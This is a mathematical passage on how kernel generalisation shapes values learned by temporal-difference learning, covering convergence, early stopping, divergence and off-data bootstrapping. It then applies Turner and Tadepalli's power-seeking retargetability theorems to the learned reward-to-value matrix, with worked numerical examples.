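The formula for a finite dataset gives the same answer. Suppose every next state in the data is also the start of some recorded transition, and let $P$ contain the recorded transitions. Each row of $K(X',X)$ is then a copy of the row of $K(X,X)$ that belongs to the next state, so $K(X',X) = P\,K(X,X)$. Writing $K$ for $K(X,X)$, the converged matrix for the trained states is

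$$M = K\,[K - \gamma PK]^{-1} = K K^{-1}(I-\gamma P)^{-1} = (I-\gamma P)^{-1}.$$

*Loss Dynamics of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning* (Bordelon, Masset and colleagues, 2023) states this result in an appendix for linear TD with more features than states. The result also holds for a network with a fixed kernel, because the network's initial gradients serve as the features. If we make the same substitution in the formula for the offset $b$, we find that $b$ is zero at every trained state, so the random initialization does not affect the final values there either.

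In numerical analysis terms, $K$ is a preconditioner, a matrix that changes the path of an iterative solver but not the solution. *A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy RL* (2025) uses preconditioning to relate TD to fitted Q-iteration and to work out when each method converges. Fitted Q-iteration refits the model to a frozen target before each update of that target.

A network with more parameters than states can represent the same values with many parameter settings. *Almost Sure Convergence of Linear Temporal Difference Learning with Arbitrary Features* (Wang and Zhang, 2024) proves that when linear TD learns from the agent's own stream of experience, the weights approach a bounded set, and all weights in that set give the same values at almost every state. The proof uses step sizes that shrink over time, for example like $1/(t+1)$.

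With a constant step size $\eta$, the values can keep fluctuating. When transitions are random, individual TD errors are not zero even at the exact values, so each batch still changes the weights. In the theory of Bordelon and colleagues, the squared error reaches a plateau that scales as $\eta\gamma^2/B$, where $B$ is the number of episodes in a batch. They also found plateaus of the predicted kind when they evaluated a fixed policy in MountainCar, a standard test problem. The features, and hence the kernel, affect the fluctuations, but the fluctuations do not shift the average over runs, because each update is linear in the weights and the batches are independent (derived here).

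With infinitely many states, $K$ is no longer a finite matrix to invert, but a similar result holds for universal kernels, whose functions can approximate any square-integrable function arbitrarily well. *A Non-asymptotic Analysis of Non-parametric Temporal-Difference Learning* (Berthier, Kobeissi and Bach, 2022) proves that regularised TD with such a kernel can converge to the exact value function even when that function lies outside the kernel's function space. The kernel still affects how fast TD converges, which depends on how regular the exact value function is relative to the kernel.

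The cancellation applies only to states in the training data. At any other state $x$, the network interpolates, as Lyle and colleagues show:

$$V_t(x) = V_0(x) + K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\big[V_t(X) - V_0(X)\big].$$

In the earlier two-transition example, the interpolation weights for the untrained state 3 are 0.67 on state 1 and −0.13 on state 2. Applying them to the exact values gives the same row as before, $(0.67, 0.4)$. More training on the same data makes the values at states 1 and 2 exact, but the kernel still determines the weights.

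### Stopping before convergence

Real training runs stop after a finite time $t$, when the remaining error is $e^{-tG}$ times the initial error, with $G = KD(I-\gamma P)$. The part of the error along an eigenvector of $G$ with eigenvalue $\mu$ is multiplied by $e^{-t\mu}$. The kernel affects how fast each part shrinks, and therefore which parts of the values have nearly converged when training stops.

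For a table, the rates depend only on the transitions and the sampling. Lyle and colleagues call a value function smooth if

$$\sum_x \big|V(x) - \mathbb{E}[V(x')]\big|$$

is small, where $x'$ is the state after $x$. For an eigenvector of $P$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, each term is $1-\lambda$ times the size of the entry. An eigenvector with $\lambda = 1$ doesn't change from one step to the next on average, and one with $\lambda = -1$ flips its sign at every step. Their Observation 4.1 follows from the rate of $1-\gamma\lambda$ given earlier: tabular TD fits the smooth components last. Regression on complete observed returns, known as Monte Carlo learning, would fit all components at the same rate.

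Kernels usually have the opposite effect. A typical kernel has its largest eigenvalues for functions that vary little between similar inputs, so ordinary kernel regression learns those functions first. Both effects act at once in TD learning.

An example derived here shows how they combine. Suppose there are two states, each step leads to either of them with equal probability, $\gamma = 0.9$, and training samples both equally. The kernel is 1 for a state with itself and $k$ between the two. The error in the average of the two values then shrinks at rate $0.05(1+k)$, and the error in the gap between them at rate $0.5(1-k)$. Rewards of $(2,0)$ have exact values of $(11,9)$. Starting from zero, training reaches the following values at $t=2$:

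| Kernel entry $k$ | Rate for the average | Rate for the gap | Values at $t=2$ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (table) | 0.05 | 0.5 | (1.58, 0.32) | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.25 | (1.79, 1.00) | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.095 | 0.05 | (1.83, 1.64) | 0.19 |

The average is the smooth component here, and a table fits it last. If $k$ exceeds about 0.82, the average instead converges faster than the gap. With $k = 0.999$ the matrix is still invertible, so in theory the kernel cancels out of the final values. But the gap takes a thousand times as long to converge as in a table, which is too long for any realistic training run.

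"Last" refers to the fraction of the error that remains. In the table, the average and half the gap start growing at the same speed, but the average has to reach 10 and half the gap only has to reach 1. Smooth components of the values take longer because they add up rewards over many steps, which makes their final values larger.

A small TD error is weak evidence that training is nearly finished. In the example, an error of 1 in the average produces TD errors of 0.1, while an error of 1 in half the gap produces TD errors of 1. Lyle and colleagues prove more generally that each component's contribution to the squared TD error includes a factor of $(1-\gamma\lambda)^2$.

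The rewards determine how much of the value function lies in the slow components. Bordelon and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense reward function using the same features in a two-dimensional navigation task. The values for the dense rewards had more weight in the fast components, and TD learned them faster. Permuting the rewards can therefore change how far the values are from convergence when training stops.

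Smooth components also matter most for generalisation, because a smooth kernel extends them best to new states. Lyle and colleagues argue that TD supplies these components too late for the kernel to generalise well. They tested part of this argument on random walks over random graphs, using a kernel made from the 20 smoothest eigenvectors and training by regression on a random subset of states. As the subset grew, predictions at the other states improved when the targets were the true values, but not when the targets were only the least smooth part of the values. The lack of improvement is nearly guaranteed, because the kernel contains only smooth functions. More informatively, targets based on a few steps of reward also generalised worse than targets based on many steps.

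Changing batches have an effect similar to early stopping. In the setting of St-Arnaud and colleagues, training usually moves to a new batch before fitting the current one completely, so the kernel affects the values again with each batch. This effect fades only if the batches keep covering all the states and training as a whole converges.

### Too few features, or a penalty on the weights

If the network has fewer parameters than there are states, $K$ is singular. The linearised network cannot produce the patterns of values that correspond to the zero eigenvalues of $K$, so training can stop while TD errors remain. Bordelon and colleagues call the resulting gap an irreducible value error.

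The earlier one-parameter model, with values of $w$ and $2w$, can be applied to the two states in the example above. Its converged solution, derived here from the formula for linear TD, is $w = (r_1 + 2r_2)/0.95$. Rewards of $(2,0)$ give values of $(2.1, 4.2)$, compared with exact values of $(11,9)$. Rewards of $(0,2)$ give $(4.2, 8.4)$, compared with $(9,11)$. The model ranks state 2 higher in both cases because $2w$ is larger than $w$ whenever $w$ is positive.

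TD does not find the best values this model can represent. The least-squares fit to $(11,9)$ is $(5.8, 11.6)$, with a root-mean-square error of 4.1, compared with 7.1 for the TD solution. TD makes the feature-weighted sum of its remaining TD errors zero, which is a different condition from minimizing the distance to the exact values. Its error is 1.7 times the least-squares error, well within the tenfold limit given earlier.

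Even a singular kernel partly cancels. Substitution shows that mixing the features with any invertible matrix leaves the formula for $M$ unchanged. So when the values start at zero, the values they converge to depend on which value functions the kernel can represent, but not on the relative weights it gives them.

With a penalty on the weights, the strength of the kernel matters too. Berthier and colleagues analyse TD with a term that pulls the estimate back towards zero, and prove that the resulting equation has exactly one solution for any positive penalty. For finitely many states, with a penalty of strength $\nu$, it reads

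$$KD\,(r + \gamma PV - V) = \nu V, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = (G + \nu I)^{-1} KD\,r.$$

This is the penalty from the earlier formula for $M_\beta$, with $\nu$ equal to $\beta$ divided by the number of transitions. Along an eigenvector of $G$ with eigenvalue $\mu$, the penalised solution keeps a fraction $\mu/(\mu+\nu)$ of the exact value (derived here). The penalty resembles early stopping because it most strongly shrinks the components that training learns most slowly.

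In the two-state example with rewards $(2,0)$, a penalty of $\nu = 0.05$ gives values of $(6.8, 5.2)$ when $k = 0.5$ and $(7.1, 6.1)$ when $k = 0.9$. The more strongly generalising kernel preserves more of the average value but less of the gap between the two states. The exact gap is 2, and the penalty reduces it to 1.7 when $k = 0.5$ and to 1.0 when $k = 0.9$.

### Bootstrapping from states outside the data

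A third exception arises when the data contain a transition into a state but none out of it. The network then uses its own prediction at that state as part of a target and never corrects the prediction. This is common when an agent learns from a fixed dataset, because the policy under evaluation may choose an action missing from the dataset.

Take a dataset with one transition, from state 1 to state 2, and let $k_{11} = 1$, $k_{12} = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. The formula of Zanger and colleagues gives average values over random initialisations of

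$$V(1) = \frac{k_{11}}{k_{11} - \gamma k_{12}}\,r_1 = \frac{1}{0.19}\,r_1 \approx 5.26\,r_1, \qquad V(2) = \frac{k_{12}}{k_{11} - \gamma k_{12}}\,r_1 = \frac{0.9}{0.19}\,r_1 \approx 4.74\,r_1.$$

The reward at state 2 doesn't affect either value, because no recorded transition contains it. The values still satisfy the only equation the data provide, because $r_1 + 0.9 \times 4.74\,r_1 = 5.26\,r_1$. The TD error is zero and training has converged, but the value of state 2 comes entirely from the kernel.

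Every update that raises the value of state 1 also raises the value of state 2 by 0.9 times as much, and this raises the target for state 1. The network ends up valuing state 1 almost as if the agent stayed there and collected $r_1$ repeatedly. $V(1)$ would be $r_1$ if $k_{12}$ were 0, and $10\,r_1$, the exact value of staying in state 1 forever, if $k_{12}$ were 1. The same data can lead to any value in this range, depending on the kernel.

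The effect of the random initial predictions doesn't cancel either. With $r_1 = 0$ and initial predictions of 0.1 at state 1 and −0.1 at state 2, the trained values are −0.9 and −1.0 (derived here), so training has amplified small initial predictions into errors about ten times as large.

Zanger and colleagues use this sensitivity to detect missing data. In one example, the dataset covers a chain of states but contains only one of the two available actions, and the policy under evaluation takes the other action at some point. The values of all earlier states then depend on a prediction that training never corrects. When they trained 128 networks from different random initializations, the value estimates differed most early in the chain, where a policy still had many chances to take the missing action.

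Zanger and colleagues also tested their estimate of the disagreement between networks with agents in grid worlds with coloured doors. The data came from a policy that was expert but failed systematically on some tasks, and an agent could reject some of the tasks before starting. In the largest grids, agents that used the estimate to decide which tasks to reject had an average return of 6.7, compared with 3.4 for agents that rejected tasks at random. Disagreement between randomly initialised networks can therefore help identify values that the data leave undetermined, although the networks still generalise badly from such data.

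Theorem 4.2 of Lyle and colleagues describes the general case. It splits the states into a set that training updates and a set that it does not, and gives the change in all the values as

$$\frac{dV(X_{\text{all}})}{dt} = K(X_{\text{all}}, X_{\text{train}})\,\big[r + \gamma PV - V\big](X_{\text{train}}).$$

The bracket contains TD errors only at trained states, but the term $PV$ can include predictions at untrained states. Unlike in ordinary regression, these predictions affect training, so strong generalisation can destabilise training as well as bias it.

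### When the values blow up

In the same chain with $k_{12} = 2$, the quantity $k_{11} - \gamma k_{12}$ is −0.8, and the TD error grows instead of shrinking, as in the earlier one-parameter example of divergence. Starting from zero,

$$V(1) = 1.25\,r_1\,\big(e^{0.8t} - 1\big), \qquad V(2) = 2\,V(1).$$

With $r_1 = 1$, the value of state 1 reaches 67 by $t=5$. The formula for the converged value still gives $V(1) = -1.25\,r_1$, which solves the equation, but training moves away from it. One therefore has to check convergence before using the formula.

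A kernel entry of 2 requires the gradient at state 2 to be at least twice as long as the gradient at state 1, because an inner product cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths. If all gradients had the same length, $k_{11} - \gamma k_{12}$ could never be negative. For this reason, Zanger and colleagues suggest controlling gradient lengths, and they point to recent methods that do so with layer normalisation, which rescales the activity within each layer.

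Equal lengths are enough for a single transition but not for two, as a small example derived here shows. Suppose states 1 and 2 both lead to an untrained state 3. All three gradients have length 1, those at states 1 and 2 are orthogonal, and the one at state 3 points halfway between them, so its kernel entry with each is 0.71. With $\gamma = 0.9$,

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & -0.64 \\ -0.64 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix}.$$

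Updates at either state raise the target that both states share. As a result, the average of the two TD errors grows at a rate of about 0.27, while the difference between them shrinks at rate 1.

Lyle and colleagues found a similar problem on a ring of 50 states, where the agent always moves to the next state and training covers only the first 40. They used a radial basis function kernel, which equals 1 between a state and itself and falls off with distance. At $\gamma = 0.99$, TD diverged when the kernel was wide, while Monte Carlo learning with the same kernel did not. The TD runs lasted at most 100 steps, too short to show whether the growth was unlimited or a long but temporary rise, which is also possible when $A$ is not symmetric.

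Training on every state does not guarantee stability. The earlier chain with $k_{12}=2$ is an example if state 2 leads back to itself, $k_{22}=5$ and training now samples state 2 as well. The kernel is invertible, so if training converges, it reaches the exact values. The eigenvalues of $G$ show that it converges only if more than about 62% of the samples come from state 2. With equal sampling, the values oscillate with growing amplitude. An agent that follows the policy would eventually stay in state 2, so sampling both states equally departs from its behaviour.

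This mismatch between the sampled states and the policy's own long-run behaviour is the main threat under a fixed kernel. If $D$ contains the policy's long-run frequencies, averaging over the next state cannot increase the weighted mean square of the values. It follows that

$$V^\top D(I-\gamma P)V \;\ge\; (1-\gamma)\,V^\top D V \;>\; 0$$

for any nonzero $V$ if the policy keeps visiting every state. Brandfonbrener and Bruna (2019), in *Geometric Insights into the Convergence of Nonlinear TD Learning*, use this property, which means that tabular TD always converges. Multiplying by a fixed invertible kernel keeps the real parts of the eigenvalues positive, because $K$ is symmetric and positive definite. A fixed kernel therefore cannot cause divergence when training follows the policy's own frequencies.

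Irreversible transitions add a risk if the kernel changes during training. In an irreversible environment, the agent tends to move around loops in one direction, which makes $D(I-\gamma P)$ asymmetric. The values then rotate around the exact solution as they approach it, and a kernel that suppresses some directions more than others can push them away from it instead. Brandfonbrener and Bruna's convergence result for nearly reversible environments applies if the kernel's condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue, stays below a coefficient that measures how reversible the environment is.

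For three states visited in a fixed cycle with $\gamma=0.9$, the coefficient is about 7.9. A kernel with entries of 1 on the diagonal and $c$ elsewhere satisfies the condition if $c$ is positive and below about 0.70. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Agazzi and Lu point out that their convergence result for lazy training holds regardless of how reversible the environment is.

Brandfonbrener and Bruna also prove that for any environment in which $D(I-\gamma P)$ has a non-real eigenvalue, some model diverges from every starting point. They describe the construction as "somewhat pathological", and its kernel is always singular. In numerical experiments on the spiral model discussed earlier, either adding enough reverse transitions or using three observed rewards in each target before bootstrapping restored convergence. For a class of models that includes ReLU networks, they prove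 that the size of the values cannot stay above a bound set by the rewards and the discount factor. That theorem also assumes sampling at the policy's own frequencies, so it does not apply when an agent learns from another policy's data.

When values do blow up under a fixed kernel, the rewards have surprisingly little influence on how. The TD errors follow $\delta_t = e^{-tA}\delta_0$. Suppose $A$ has a single real eigenvalue $-g$, with $g>0$, and all its other eigenvalues have larger real parts. Let $u$ be the corresponding right eigenvector and $w$ the left eigenvector, scaled so that $w^\top u = 1$. After a while, this component dominates, and the values are approximately

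$$f_t(x) \approx \frac{e^{gt}}{g}\;K(x,X)\,u\;\,(w^\top \delta_0), \qquad \delta_0 = r + \gamma f_0(X') - f_0(X).$$

This formula is derived here. The growth rate $g$ and the pattern of values $K(x,X)u$ depend only on the kernel, the recorded transitions, how often training samples each transition, and the discount factor. If the sampling is uneven, the sampling fractions multiply the columns of $A$. The rewards affect the blow-up only through the number $w^\top\delta_0$, which sets its sign and size. In the exceptional case where this number is exactly zero, the dominant component never grows.

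In the example with the shared untrained state, the values at states 1, 2 and 3 grow in the proportions 1 : 1 : 1.41. If they start from zero, they go to plus infinity when $r_1 + r_2$ is positive and to minus infinity when it is negative. The difference $V(1) - V(2)$ still converges to $r_1 - r_2$, so the comparison between these two states remains correct. If the leading eigenvalues are a complex pair, the values oscillate as they grow, and the rewards also affect the timing of the oscillation.

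A large enough penalty on the weights stops the growth. *Regularized Q-learning* (2022) attributes divergence to a mismatch between the sampling distribution and the policy's long-run distribution, and adds a regularisation term to Q-learning to make it converge. In the one-transition chain with $k_{12}=2$, a penalty of $\beta = 1$ gives $V(1) = 5\,r_1$, and $\beta = 2$ gives $V(1) = 0.83\,r_1$. Training converges in both cases, but the value depends largely on the penalty's strength, and the reward at state 2 still has no effect.

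In a finite-width network, the exponential formula describes only the start of a blow-up. As the errors accumulate, the parameters move far enough from their initial values to change the kernel, and the growth may then speed up, slow down or stop. Yue and colleagues have measured how accurate a kernel-based prediction is for trained networks.

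## Which reward permutations change the resulting policy?

With a fixed kernel, a single matrix $M$ gives the learned values for every permutation of the rewards, without retraining. But an agent's choice depends only on how its options compare, so many changes in the values leave the policy unchanged. A permutation changes the policy only if it reverses the order of two options that matter for the choice, and whether it can do so depends on how those options' rows of $M$ differ.

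### Counting over an orbit

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli write $f(X \mid \theta)$ for the probability that a decision process with parameter $\theta$ picks an outcome from the set $X$. For a trained agent, $\theta$ can be the reward vector $r$, and the process includes both training and the agent's later choice. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) restates the definitions in this form for an agent choosing between two sets of actions in a given state.

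A process is simply retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if there is a single permutation $\phi$ such that, for every reward vector $r$,

$$f(A \mid r) > f(B \mid r) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f(A \mid \phi r) < f(B \mid \phi r).$$

Applying the same permutation to two different reward vectors gives two different vectors, so $\phi$ maps the members of an orbit that lead to $A$ to distinct members that lead to $B$. Every orbit therefore has at least as many members that lead to $B$ as to $A$.

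Multiple retargetability turns this into a ratio. For each orbit, there must be $n$ permutations $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_n$ that meet three conditions:

- Each of them turns every preference for $A$ in the orbit into a preference for $B$.
- The permuted reward vectors are still allowed, which matters if the theory excludes some rewards from the start.
- Two different permutations never produce the same vector from vectors that lead to $A$.

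Each vector that leads to $A$ is then matched with $n$ vectors that lead to $B$, with no overlaps. Turner and Tadepalli write the conclusion as $f(B \mid r) \ge^{n}_{\text{most}} f(A \mid r)$, which means that every orbit has at least $n$ times as many vectors with $f(B) > f(A)$ as with $f(B) < f(A)$.

The running example is a Pac-Man player who can die to a ghost (set $A$) or reach a cherry or an apple (set $B$). A player who maximises utility picks an outcome from the larger set, $B$, in four of the six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes, as in the earlier example with two outcomes behind a door. Here $n = 2$, because one can swap the ghost's utility with the cherry's or the apple's.

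Ties count for neither side. A player who picks at random among outcomes with a utility of at least 3 is more likely to get fruit than the ghost in two of the six cases, and equally likely to get either in the other four. The relation still holds because the ghost is never more likely.

A process that never prefers $A$ also satisfies the definition, because it has no preference for $A$ to reverse. An agent that ignores the rewards and picks one of the three outcomes at random is therefore retargetable from the ghost to the fruit, even though permuting the rewards does not affect it. An agent that always picks the ghost is not retargetable. So a count in favour of $B$ does not by itself show that the agent responds to its rewards.

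The count also gives every member of an orbit equal weight, even those a designer would be unlikely to choose. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that such theorems do not establish a strong enough claim to support the argument for existential risk.

### Applying the theorem to learned values

Checking every orbit is rarely possible, but Theorem A.13 of Turner and Tadepalli gives a sufficient condition in terms of the options. It represents each option by a vector $x$ and the agent's utilities by a vector $u$. The choice rule must depend on the options only through the inner products $x^\top u$ and the number of options. If $x$ lists the probabilities of the outcomes, $x^\top u$ is the option's expected utility.

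Many decision rules qualify, including taking the best option, taking the worst, choosing with probabilities proportional to $e^{x^\top u/T}$, and drawing a few options at random and keeping the best.

Let $C$ be the set of all available options, with $A$ and $B$ as subsets. $B$ contains $n$ copies of $A$ if there are $n$ permutations $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n$ with these properties:

- Applying $\phi_i$ to the entries of every vector in $A$ gives a set $B_i$ that lies inside $B$.
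- Each $\phi_i$ is its own inverse, so it only swaps pairs of entries.
- Each $\phi_i$ maps every other copy $B_j$ to itself.

If every $\phi_i$ also maps $C$ to itself, then $p(B \mid u) \ge^n_{\text{most}} p(A \mid u)$, where $p$ is the probability of choosing an option from the given set.

The proof uses the fact that an inner product stays the same when both vectors are permuted in the same way. Permuting the utilities by $\phi_i$ therefore gives $B_i$ the scores that $A$ had, and vice versa. If the agent preferred $A$ at first, then

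$$p(B \mid \phi_i u) \ge p(B_i \mid \phi_i u) = p(A \mid u) > p(B \mid u) \ge p(B_i \mid u) = p(A \mid \phi_i u),$$

so the preference reverses. The condition on the other copies ensures that different permutations lead to different vectors.

The option vectors in this argument need not be probabilities. Turner and Tadepalli note that their results hold for arbitrary real vectors, so the argument also applies to the rows of $M$. This application and the test, examples and numbers that follow are derived here, except where a source is named.

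Suppose training starts from zero output, so there is no offset. If the options are states to enter, the learned score of state $x$ is the inner product of $r$ with row $x$ of $M$. If they are actions in a state $s$, the score of action $a$ is $r_s + \gamma\, p_a^\top M r$, where $p_a$ is the vector of next-state probabilities. This is also the inner product of $r$ with a fixed vector. Theorem A.13 therefore applies to a fixed-kernel learner when the vectors for $B$ contain $n$ permuted copies of the vectors for $A$ and the permutations preserve the whole choice set.

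With exact values, the rows of the reward-to-value matrix are discounted visit counts, so they have no negative entries. In an environment without terminal states, each row sums to $1/(1-\gamma)$. Learned rows can have negative entries and unequal sums. An environment can therefore contain the required copies even if the learned matrix does not. The theorem then gives no guarantee about the trained agent.

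### An exact test for two options

Suppose the agent chooses between two single options, $A$ and $B$, with rows $m_A$ and $m_B$, and let $d = m_A - m_B$ be nonzero. The agent picks $A$ when $d^\top r > 0$ and $B$ when $d^\top r < 0$. A retargeting permutation, which turns every reward vector for which the agent picks $A$ into one for which it picks $B$, exists if and only if permuting the entries of $d$ can give $-d$.

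Permuting the rewards by $\Pi$ changes the comparison from $d^\top r$ to $d^\top \Pi r = (\Pi^\top d)^\top r$. If $\Pi^\top d = -d$, this equals $-d^\top r$, so every strict preference reverses.

For the other direction, suppose $\Pi$ retargets the choice, and let $e = \Pi^\top d$. Then $e^\top r$ is negative whenever $d^\top r$ is positive. Take any $r_0$ with $d^\top r_0 = 0$. Adding a tiny positive multiple of $d$ to $r_0$ makes $d^\top r$ positive, so $e^\top r_0$ cannot be positive. The same holds for $-r_0$, so $e^\top r_0 = 0$. Since $e$ is orthogonal to every vector orthogonal to $d$, it must be a negative multiple of $d$. Permuting entries does not change a vector's length, so $e = -d$.

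In practice, one checks that every positive entry of $d$ has a negative partner of the same size. The entries then sum to zero, so the two rows must have equal sums. With only two rewards, equal row sums are also sufficient, because $d$ then has the form $(a, -a)$.

The earlier example with two states passes the test throughout training. At $t = 3.7$ its rows were $(1, 0.5)$ and $(0.33, 1.17)$, which both sum to 1.5, and $d = (0.67, -0.67)$. In general, $d$ equals $\tfrac43(1-q)$ times $(1,-1)$, where $q$ falls from 1 to 0. This is why the agent already chose correctly under both reward assignments at $t = 3.7$.

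A comparison with an untrained state can fail the test. In the earlier two-transition example, state 1 had the row $(1, 1)$ and the untrained state 3 had the row $(0.67, 0.4)$. The difference, $(0.33, 0.6)$, has no negative entries, so an agent choosing between these states would pick state 1 for any positive rewards, in any order.

Exact values can fail the test as well. Suppose option $A$ always leads to outcome 1, while option $B$ leads to outcome 2 or 3 with equal probability. Then $d = (1, -0.5, -0.5)$, whose entries sum to zero but cannot be rearranged into $(-1, 0.5, 0.5)$. If the rewards are 10, 9 and 0, $A$ is the better choice in four of the six ways to assign them to the outcomes. If they are 10, 1 and 0, $B$ is better in four of the six. If the designer could use only 10, 1 and 0, swapping the rewards of outcomes 1 and 2 would turn every choice of $A$ into a choice of $B$. The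 test is stricter because the same permutation has to work for every reward vector.

If the test is passed, the resulting policies choose $A$ and $B$ equally often in every orbit, because the permutation that turns choices of $A$ into choices of $B$ also does the reverse. A majority can choose $B$ across all orbits only if $B$ contains more than one option.

### Permutations that relabel the values

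Some permutations have a particularly simple effect on the learned values. Suppose $\Pi$ commutes with $K$, $D$ and $P$, which means that applying it before or after each of these matrices gives the same result. It then commutes with $G = KD(I-\gamma P)$, with the exponential $e^{-tG}$ and with the inverse of $I - \gamma P$. It therefore commutes with the whole reward-to-value matrix, and

$$M_t\,\Pi r = \Pi\, M_t\, r.$$

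If the permutation moves a reward from state $i$ to state $j$, then at every moment of training, state $j$ has the learned value that state $i$ would have had under the original rewards. The permutation only reassigns the same values among the states.

All three matrices matter. In the earlier two-state example, swapping the states commutes with the kernel and with equal sampling, but not with $P$, because only state 2 is permanent. Swapping the rewards therefore did not simply swap the exact values. It still reversed the choice, so a permutation can retarget the policy without commuting with all three matrices.

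Commuting permutations supply the copies that Theorem A.13 requires. If $\Pi$ commutes with $M_t$ and moves state $i$ to state $j$, then row $j$ of $M_t$ is a permutation of row $i$. For example, suppose six terminal outcomes come in three pairs, with a kernel entry of 0.9 within each pair and zero between pairs. Let $A$ be the first pair and $B$ the other two, and let training sample all the outcomes equally often. Exchanging the first pair with either of the others commutes with the kernel. $B$ therefore contains two copies of $A$ throughout training, and the learner prefers $B$ at least twice as often as $A$, even though the network generalises strongly. This counting argument can fail when generalisation differs between $A$ and $B$.

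### An example in which early stopping reverses the count

Consider three terminal outcomes. Set $A$ contains outcome 1, and set $B$ contains outcomes 2 and 3. An agent picks the outcome with the highest learned value. Each outcome has a kernel entry of 1 with itself, outcomes 2 and 3 have an entry of 0.9 with each other, and outcome 1 has an entry of zero with both. Training samples the outcomes equally often and starts from zero output. There are no next states to bootstrap from, so with the equal sampling weights absorbed into the unit of time,

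$$V_t = (I - e^{-tK})\,r.$$

At $t = 1$ the matrix is

$$M_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.632 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.473 & 0.378 \\ 0 & 0.378 & 0.473 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first row cannot be rearranged into either of the other two, so $B$ contains no copy of $A$. With exact values, the rows would be $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and $B$ would contain two copies of $A$.

Now assign rewards of 10, 9 and 0 to the outcomes in all six ways. The exact values put the best outcome in $B$ in four cases. The learner at $t = 1$ picks $A$ in four cases:

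| Rewards of outcomes 1, 2, 3 | Exact choice | Learned values at $t=1$ | Learner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 0 | A | 6.32, 4.26, 3.40 | A |
| 10, 0, 9 | A | 6.32, 3.40, 4.26 | A |
| 9, 10, 0 | B | 5.69, 4.73, 3.78 | A |
| 9, 0, 10 | B | 5.69, 3.78, 4.73 | A |
| 0, 10, 9 | B | 0, 8.13, 8.03 | B |
| 0, 9, 10 | B | 0, 8.03, 8.13 | B |

The difference comes from the two orderings in which the 10 and the 0 are both in $B$, where they share a kernel neighbourhood. The network quickly learns that outcomes 2 and 3 average about 5 in value (at a rate of 1.9), but it learns the gap between them slowly (at a rate of 0.1). When both good rewards are in $B$, the same generalisation between outcomes helps, and both reach values above 8.

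The reversal is temporary. For rewards of $(9, 10, 0)$, the learned values develop as follows:

| Time | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Orderings in which the learner picks $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.63 | 1.68 | 1.48 | 4 of 6 |
| 1 | 5.69 | 4.73 | 3.78 | 2 of 6 |
| 5 | 8.94 | 6.97 | 3.03 | 2 of 6 |
| 20 | 9.00 | 9.32 | 0.68 | 4 of 6 |

The count reverses at about $t = 0.28$ and returns to the exact count after about $t = 16.1$, because the kernel cancels at convergence. At the beginning, the values are proportional to $Kr = (9, 10, 9)$, which happens to have the right maximum.

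The reversal doesn't happen in every orbit. With rewards of 10, $x$ and 0, where $x$ lies between 0 and 10, the learner at $t = 1$ picks $A$ in four of the six orderings if $x$ is above about 7.5 and in two if it is below. Neither set therefore wins most of the orderings in every orbit, so the learner is not retargetable in either direction. A researcher who tested only rewards of 10, 1 and 0 would find the exact count for that orbit but could miss this failure.

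The example also bears on a conjecture by Turner and Tadepalli about training for a finite time. They consider decision processes $p_t$ that converge to a limit $p$ in which $B$ wins in most of every orbit. They expect that, under mild conditions, there is a time $T$ after which $B$ also wins in most of every orbit under $p_t$. In the example, the return time for rewards of 10, $10\rho$ and 0, with $\rho$ close to 1, is approximately

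$$T(\rho) \approx 10 \ln \frac{1}{2(1-\rho)}.$$

The time needed is 16.1 for $\rho = 0.9$, 39.1 for $\rho = 0.99$ and 62.1 for $\rho = 0.999$. The choice eventually becomes correct for every reward vector with distinct entries, but no single time works for all of them. The conjecture would need a condition that excludes this case, such as a minimum relative gap between rewards. In the example, a finite $T$ always exists for a single orbit without ties, because the orbit contains only finitely many reward vectors.

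### Kernels that treat all states alike

The exact count would hold throughout training if outcome 1 were related to outcomes 2 and 3 as they are to each other. A kernel is exchangeable if all its diagonal entries are equal and all its off-diagonal entries are equal. A lemma in *Deep Sets* (2017), about neural network layers that treat their inputs symmetrically, shows that these are exactly the matrices that commute with every permutation.

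Let the two kernel values be 1 and $k$, with $k$ below 1. For $N$ terminal outcomes that training samples equally often,

$$V_t = \big(1 - e^{-t(1-k)}\big)\,r \;+\; c_t \sum_i r_i,$$

where the second term adds the same number to every outcome's value. The factor in front of $r$ is positive, so the learned values have the same order as the rewards from the first moment of training. The learner's choices are then exact in every orbit, however early training stops.

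Fully connected networks have exchangeable kernels if their inputs are one-hot, meaning that each state has its own input coordinate, which is 1 for that state and 0 for all others. St-Arnaud and colleagues give a formula for the kernel of an infinitely wide, fully connected network with ReLU activations, which set negative signals to zero. For inputs of length 1, the kernel depends only on their inner product. Any two different one-hot inputs have an inner product of zero, so every such pair has the same kernel entry. In the normalised formula, this entry is $1/(2\pi) \approx 0.16$ with one hidden layer and about 0.23 with two, while the entry for an input paired with itself is 1.

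We can also use these numbers to check the three-outcome example, which assumed kernel entries of exactly zero. Suppose a network with one hidden layer represents outcomes 2 and 3 by inputs with an inner product of about 0.95, and outcome 1 by an input orthogonal to both. The kernel entry is then about 0.9 for outcomes 2 and 3, and about 0.16 for outcome 1 with either of them. With rewards of $(9, 10, 0)$, the learned values of outcomes 1, 2 and 3 at $t=1$ are 6.01, 5.05 and 4.10 respectively, and the learner still picks $A$ in four of the six orderings.

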